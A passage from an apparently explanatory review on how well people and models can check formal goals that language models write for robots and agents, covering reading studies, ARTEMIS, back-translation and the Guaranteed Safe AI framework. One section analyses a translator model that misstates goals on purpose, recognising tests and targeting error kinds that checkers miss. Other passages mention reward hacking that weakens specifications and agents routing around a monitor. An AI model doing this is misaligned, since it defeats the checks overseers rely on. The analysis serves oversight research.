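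Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *STL*, designed to make people think harder about each case. They gave 55 people ten specifications each, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group just read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the specification.

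| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with automatic feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the overall score of 65% is not necessarily better than the 45% of the first experiment.

Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Even correct routes could mislead people. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. An invalid specification can allow many winning routes, and the experiment required three winning routes for the answer "valid". One participant described a better strategy: imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and looking for a way the specification would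 allow it.

Most participants in these experiments had little training, they took part in a single session, and the researchers had made up the specifications. Siu and colleagues do not claim that the percentages apply to real robots. The game was also easier than real use in one respect, because its rules stated exactly what counted as a win, while a robot's owner who wants a tidy kitchen has no such list. Formal specifications are often promoted as readable, but researchers have rarely tested whether they are. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found none that had tested its specifications on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

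### Misreadings that cancel a translator's mistakes

People might do better if they only had to state what a formula means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave short LTL formulas and English sentences to students who had just studied LTL and to researchers who already knew it.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
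|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which supports having a model write the formulas and a person read them. But they still misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas had only a handful of symbols.

Half of the first group of students, nine of the 11 in the second group and two researchers misunderstood "until". They thought `p U q` allowed q never to happen, but the formula requires q to happen at some point.

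Another common mistake was reading an "always" into a formula that lacked one. The formula `r → X X X r` means that if the red light is on at the first step, it is on again at the fourth. Several people, including four researchers, thought this rule applied at every step. When writing formulas, people mostly made the opposite mistake and left out an "always" that was needed.

The two mistakes can hide each other. Suppose the owner wants every request granted and the translator writes `r → F g`, without the outer `G`. This formula covers only a request made at the first step. If the owner reads it as though it began with "always", she will think it is the rule she wanted and approve it.

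### Studies with specifications written by models

The participants in these experiments read specifications written by people. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 that involve a model do not measure whether readers find the model's mistakes.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications for 14 C functions. They gave the model-written specifications about the same marks as the reference versions for clarity and for how well they captured what the program should do. *SpecSyn* did not measure how many wrong specifications the students would have recognised. Since people tend to approve specifications, high marks are weak evidence that the specifications were right.

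In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students wrote annotations for Dafny programs and succeeded in 85.7% of the tasks for which they had a model-based tool. For every task, a program checked the annotations against tests that only a correct specification could pass. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) likewise measures how correct students' own specifications are with and without ChatGPT. Cosler and colleagues did have people correct a model's formulas in nl2spec, but those people knew the intended answer.

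The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could give owners or engineers a set of instructions paired with model-written goals, some correct and some containing errors that models actually make, and count how many of the wrong goals people approve.

### Showing behaviours instead of formulas

Users can check a formal goal by judging example behaviours instead of reading logic. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, which shows the user a run that some candidate formulas allow and others rule out. The user accepts or rejects the run, and the system discards the formulas that don't match that answer.

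For the instruction "go to the store at least twice", the run "bank, Main Street, store, store" would distinguish the faulty formula, which counts time steps and accepts the run, from the correct one, which rejects it. The owner only has to say whether one long stay counts as two visits. If each answer removes half of the candidate formulas, $k$ answers are enough to single out one of $2^k$, so 16 candidates take four questions.

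On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as earlier methods and cut manual checking effort by a factor of up to 10.83. This is the most encouraging result for human checking, and it fits the experiments on reading. Siu and colleagues had recommended letting people choose between specifications and showing them example runs, and Hurley and colleagues had suggested that software should pick out the awkward cases.

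The quality of the questions is limited by the quality of the candidates, as it is with several drafts of a domain file. If all 16 formulas leave out the ban on First Street, the owner will notice only if one of the runs happens to use that street.

Random examples are a poor replacement for well-chosen ones. If 2% of the behaviours that a goal allows would upset the owner, the chance that ten random examples include at least one of them is

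$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

The solver, however, searches for the most efficient behaviour rather than picking at random, and that may be the one that takes the book out from under the vase. The most useful single example is therefore the plan the robot is about to carry out, ideally shown in a simulator that models falling glass. Approving that plan covers only the task at hand, but for a household robot this is often all the owner needs.

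Software can also test a specification on many examples with known answers. Yang, Li and colleagues did this for 164 programming problems in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). To pass, a model-written specification had to accept the correct outputs, on average about 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems.

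That figure probably understates the quality of the specifications, because a language model had to prove formally that the specification accepts each correct output, and a failed proof counted against the specification. Even when experts had written and reviewed the specifications, the best prover completed the proofs for all the correct outputs on only 30% of the problems. The wrong outputs are more informative, because a proof that a specification accepts one of them shows that it is too permissive. But an owner who wants her soup can thrown away doesn't have a list of 756 correct outcomes to test the goal against.

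### Translating the formula back into words

The model can also explain its own formula. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that developers use such explanations to confirm that the model read a requirement as intended. Developers can catch a misreading this way if the model describes its formula accurately, as it might with the swapped destinations of the mustard and the can.

Having the model translate its formula back into English doesn't reveal the error when the model misinterprets the formal language, because it makes the same mistake in both directions. For example, a model that misinterprets `F (g ∧ X F g)` as "visit the store at least twice" will write this formula for that instruction and later translate it back into the same words. The owner sees two identical sentences, but the robot can satisfy the formula by walking into the store and standing still.

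A literal explanation can also preserve an ambiguity in the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "keep the door locked until Anna arrives", and the model writes `locked U anna`. The natural explanation is "the door stays locked until Anna arrives", which matches the instruction. But the formula also requires Anna to arrive, so if she never does, no behaviour satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues had the same difficulty with their students, whose word-for-word translations of "until" gave little evidence of what they had understood.

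A model can carry mistakes from its earlier output into later output. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the requirement about the two inertial modules, it left out an implication at the start, and its later versions built on that mistake. A back-translation should therefore come from a fresh session that doesn't include the original instruction, preferably with a different model.

Amster and colleagues measured the effect of the last condition. In their tool, the describing model normally doesn't see the request. When they showed it the request, the tool's detection rate for faulty specifications fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across four formal languages, while it accepted correct specifications at least as often as before. The descriptions had apparently become closer to the request.

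Their tool is more accurate than a single model that reads both texts, but back-translation did worse in an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite. *Mathesis* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to test both methods on formalised mathematics. Back-translation reached an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for direct comparison.

The way the errors were produced may explain part of this. The faulty specifications in the newer test were mostly mechanical edits of correct ones, such as a negated theorem or a changed number. A model wrote the statements in *Mathesis*, and people labelled them by hand. A model should be more likely to describe a mechanical edit correctly than a mistake it would have made itself. This is a guess, because the two tests also used different models and prompts.

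Even with a perfect back-translation, the reader still has to work out what the goal allows. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, the indented English rendered each formula exactly, yet people judged it no more accurately than the symbols. Comparing the back-translation with the instruction is easier than imagining every route that a sentence allows, but it only reveals where the goal departs from the instruction, not what the instruction left out.

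### Mistakes that several models make

A second model is worth most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a translator gets 2% of goals wrong and a checker misses 5% of wrong goals, one goal in 1,000 is wrong and approved. This calculation needs the checker's miss rate for the mistakes that the translator really makes, and that can be much higher than its rate for mistakes in general:

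$$P(\text{wrong and approved}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If the checker misses half of the translator's own kind of mistakes, ten goals in 1,000 get through.

The manual override requirement shows how extensive such agreement can be, since four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested got it wrong every time. With one attempt from each model, at most two could be right, so a majority vote could not have produced a correct formula. If errors were independent and each model was wrong a quarter of the time, four particular models would all fail on a single attempt about once in 256 requirements, but here it happened in a set of 15. This is only one requirement, and one of the two hardest in the set, but people want a second opinion on hard requirements in particular.

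Other evidence is less direct. Amster and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in which language models acting as judges favoured their own output, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), in which a model judging specifications missed a quarter of the failures that execution tests caught. In Amster and colleagues' own experiments, it made almost no difference whether Gemini 3.7 Flash only compared the texts or also wrote the back-translations. But the errors in that benchmark were mechanical edits, not Gemini's own mistakes, so the result shows little about how well a model catches errors it shares with the translator.

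Models can also make the same error because they work from the same source. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that methods that derive a specification from existing code commonly assume the code is correct. If the code has a bug, the specification may describe the bug as intended behaviour, and the verifier will then confirm that the code matches the specification.

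For these reasons, a test that runs the goal complements a model's opinion better than another opinion would. For example, a solver can find a run on which two formulas differ without interpreting the word "unless", which models may tend to read in a particular way.

### A translator that misstates the goal on purpose

All the error rates so far describe honest mistakes, which don't depend on whether anybody is checking. In a deliberate misstatement, the translator writes a goal that differs from the instruction but is designed to pass the checks, so its output changes with the chance of detection. That change is enough to distinguish a deliberate misstatement from a mistake, without a theory of motives.

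Testing bounds the rate of honest mistakes. If a translator makes no errors in $n$ tests, and real instructions resemble the tests, then at 95% confidence its error rate $p$ is at most the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean tests thus give an upper limit of about 0.3%. The calculation sets no limit for a translator that writes correct goals whenever it recognises a test and wrong ones otherwise, because that translator also passes a thousand tests. A translator can also pass without recognising tests. If it misstates goals only for a kind of instruction that makes up one test in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the thousand tests contains one.

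Checks also catch fewer mistakes when someone exploits the kinds they tend to miss. Suppose readers miss 5% of wrong destinations, 20% of wrong quantities and 60% of missing "always" operators. If a translator's unintentional mistakes are 80% wrong destinations, 15% wrong quantities and 5% missing operators, readers miss 10% of them overall. If a translator deliberately makes only the last kind of mistake, the same readers miss 60%. Even a low miss rate gives little protection if the translator can also test its goals on a copy of the checking model. If each wrong goal has an independent 5.5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about two-thirds of the time.

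Evidence that models would do this with formal goals is indirect. Developers and outside evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that some models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that some exploit the scoring of a task instead of doing it. In formal verification, training alone can lead a model to weaken specifications, even if it has no intention to deceive. Amster and colleagues describe *AlphaVerus* (2025), a system whose developers added a step that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy.

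No published experiment appears to have had a model write wrong formal goals on purpose and then measured how many got past human readers or other models. Existing tests of checkers tend to use obvious errors. Amster and colleagues describe plain negation of the correct statement as the easiest defect to catch, and it accounts for 92% of the faulty statements in the formal language Isabelle in their benchmark.

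A written goal does offer one defence that a goal inside a network does not. The system can store every goal together with its instruction, and an expert can later examine a random sample. The translator cannot know in advance which goals the expert will pick, so it has no test to recognise. If the expert examines a share $a$ of the goals and recognises a wrong one with probability $d$, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ misstatements is

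$$1 - (1 - a d)^m$$

If 5% of the goals are examined and there are 20 misstatements among all the goals, the chance of catching at least one is 64% for an expert who never misses a misstatement and 40% for an expert who misses half. Because the audit happens after the robot has acted, it suits a robot that tidies kitchens better than one that could do serious harm with a single wrong goal.

### Do formal goals make an agent safer?

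Some researchers want to base the safety of powerful AI systems on formal specifications. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Like a sound planner's guarantee, this one is conditional and depends on whether the specification means what people intended.

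Critics doubt that people can check a formal goal that a model wrote. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote in 2020 that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. Siu and colleagues ask researchers to stop claiming that formal specifications are inherently readable until they have evidence.

Supporters of the framework can fairly object to the percentages because volunteers with an hour of practice are a poor model for a safety review, in which specialists with tools would spend months on the specification for a dangerous system. But the specialists in the first experiment were only slightly more accurate than everyone else and no less confident when they were wrong, so supporters still need to show that longer reviews and better tools would improve the results.

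*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues of 38 studies, identifies translation into a formal specification as the bottleneck. Its main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct. Those are the 2024 scores from *Planetarium*, a benchmark that was partly faulty. Newer models score far higher on it, so the figure is out of date as a description of current models on simple planning tasks.

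The conclusion is better supported than the number. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still got about a quarter of unfamiliar formula structures wrong in tests by Schön and colleagues, and the models tested by Balyo and colleagues sometimes translated requests that had no correct translation. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty because each is based on only one or two studies in a narrow field.

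Their review includes evidence that a simpler rule can fall short, though this too comes from a single study. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions for customers, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The rule was correct about single actions but did not capture what people wanted from the whole task.

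Much of the disagreement depends on which goal people have to check. Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind a specification that many people can study before anyone relies on it. The systems described here write a new goal for each instruction, often within seconds. The two can work together. Suppose experts write a fixed rule $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, such as "never enter the bedroom", and the solver must satisfy it along with whatever goal $\varphi$ the model writes. Then

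$$L(\varphi \wedge \varphi_{\text{safe}}) \subseteq L(\varphi_{\text{safe}})$$

Whatever the solver chooses will obey the rule, however wrong the model's goal is. This requires a sound solver, an accurate world model, reliable sensors, and a translator that cannot change the rule or the meaning of its symbols. The rule protects only against harms that the experts thought of. A robot that obeys a rule to stay out of the bedroom can still put the mustard in the recycle bin and the empty can in the pantry.
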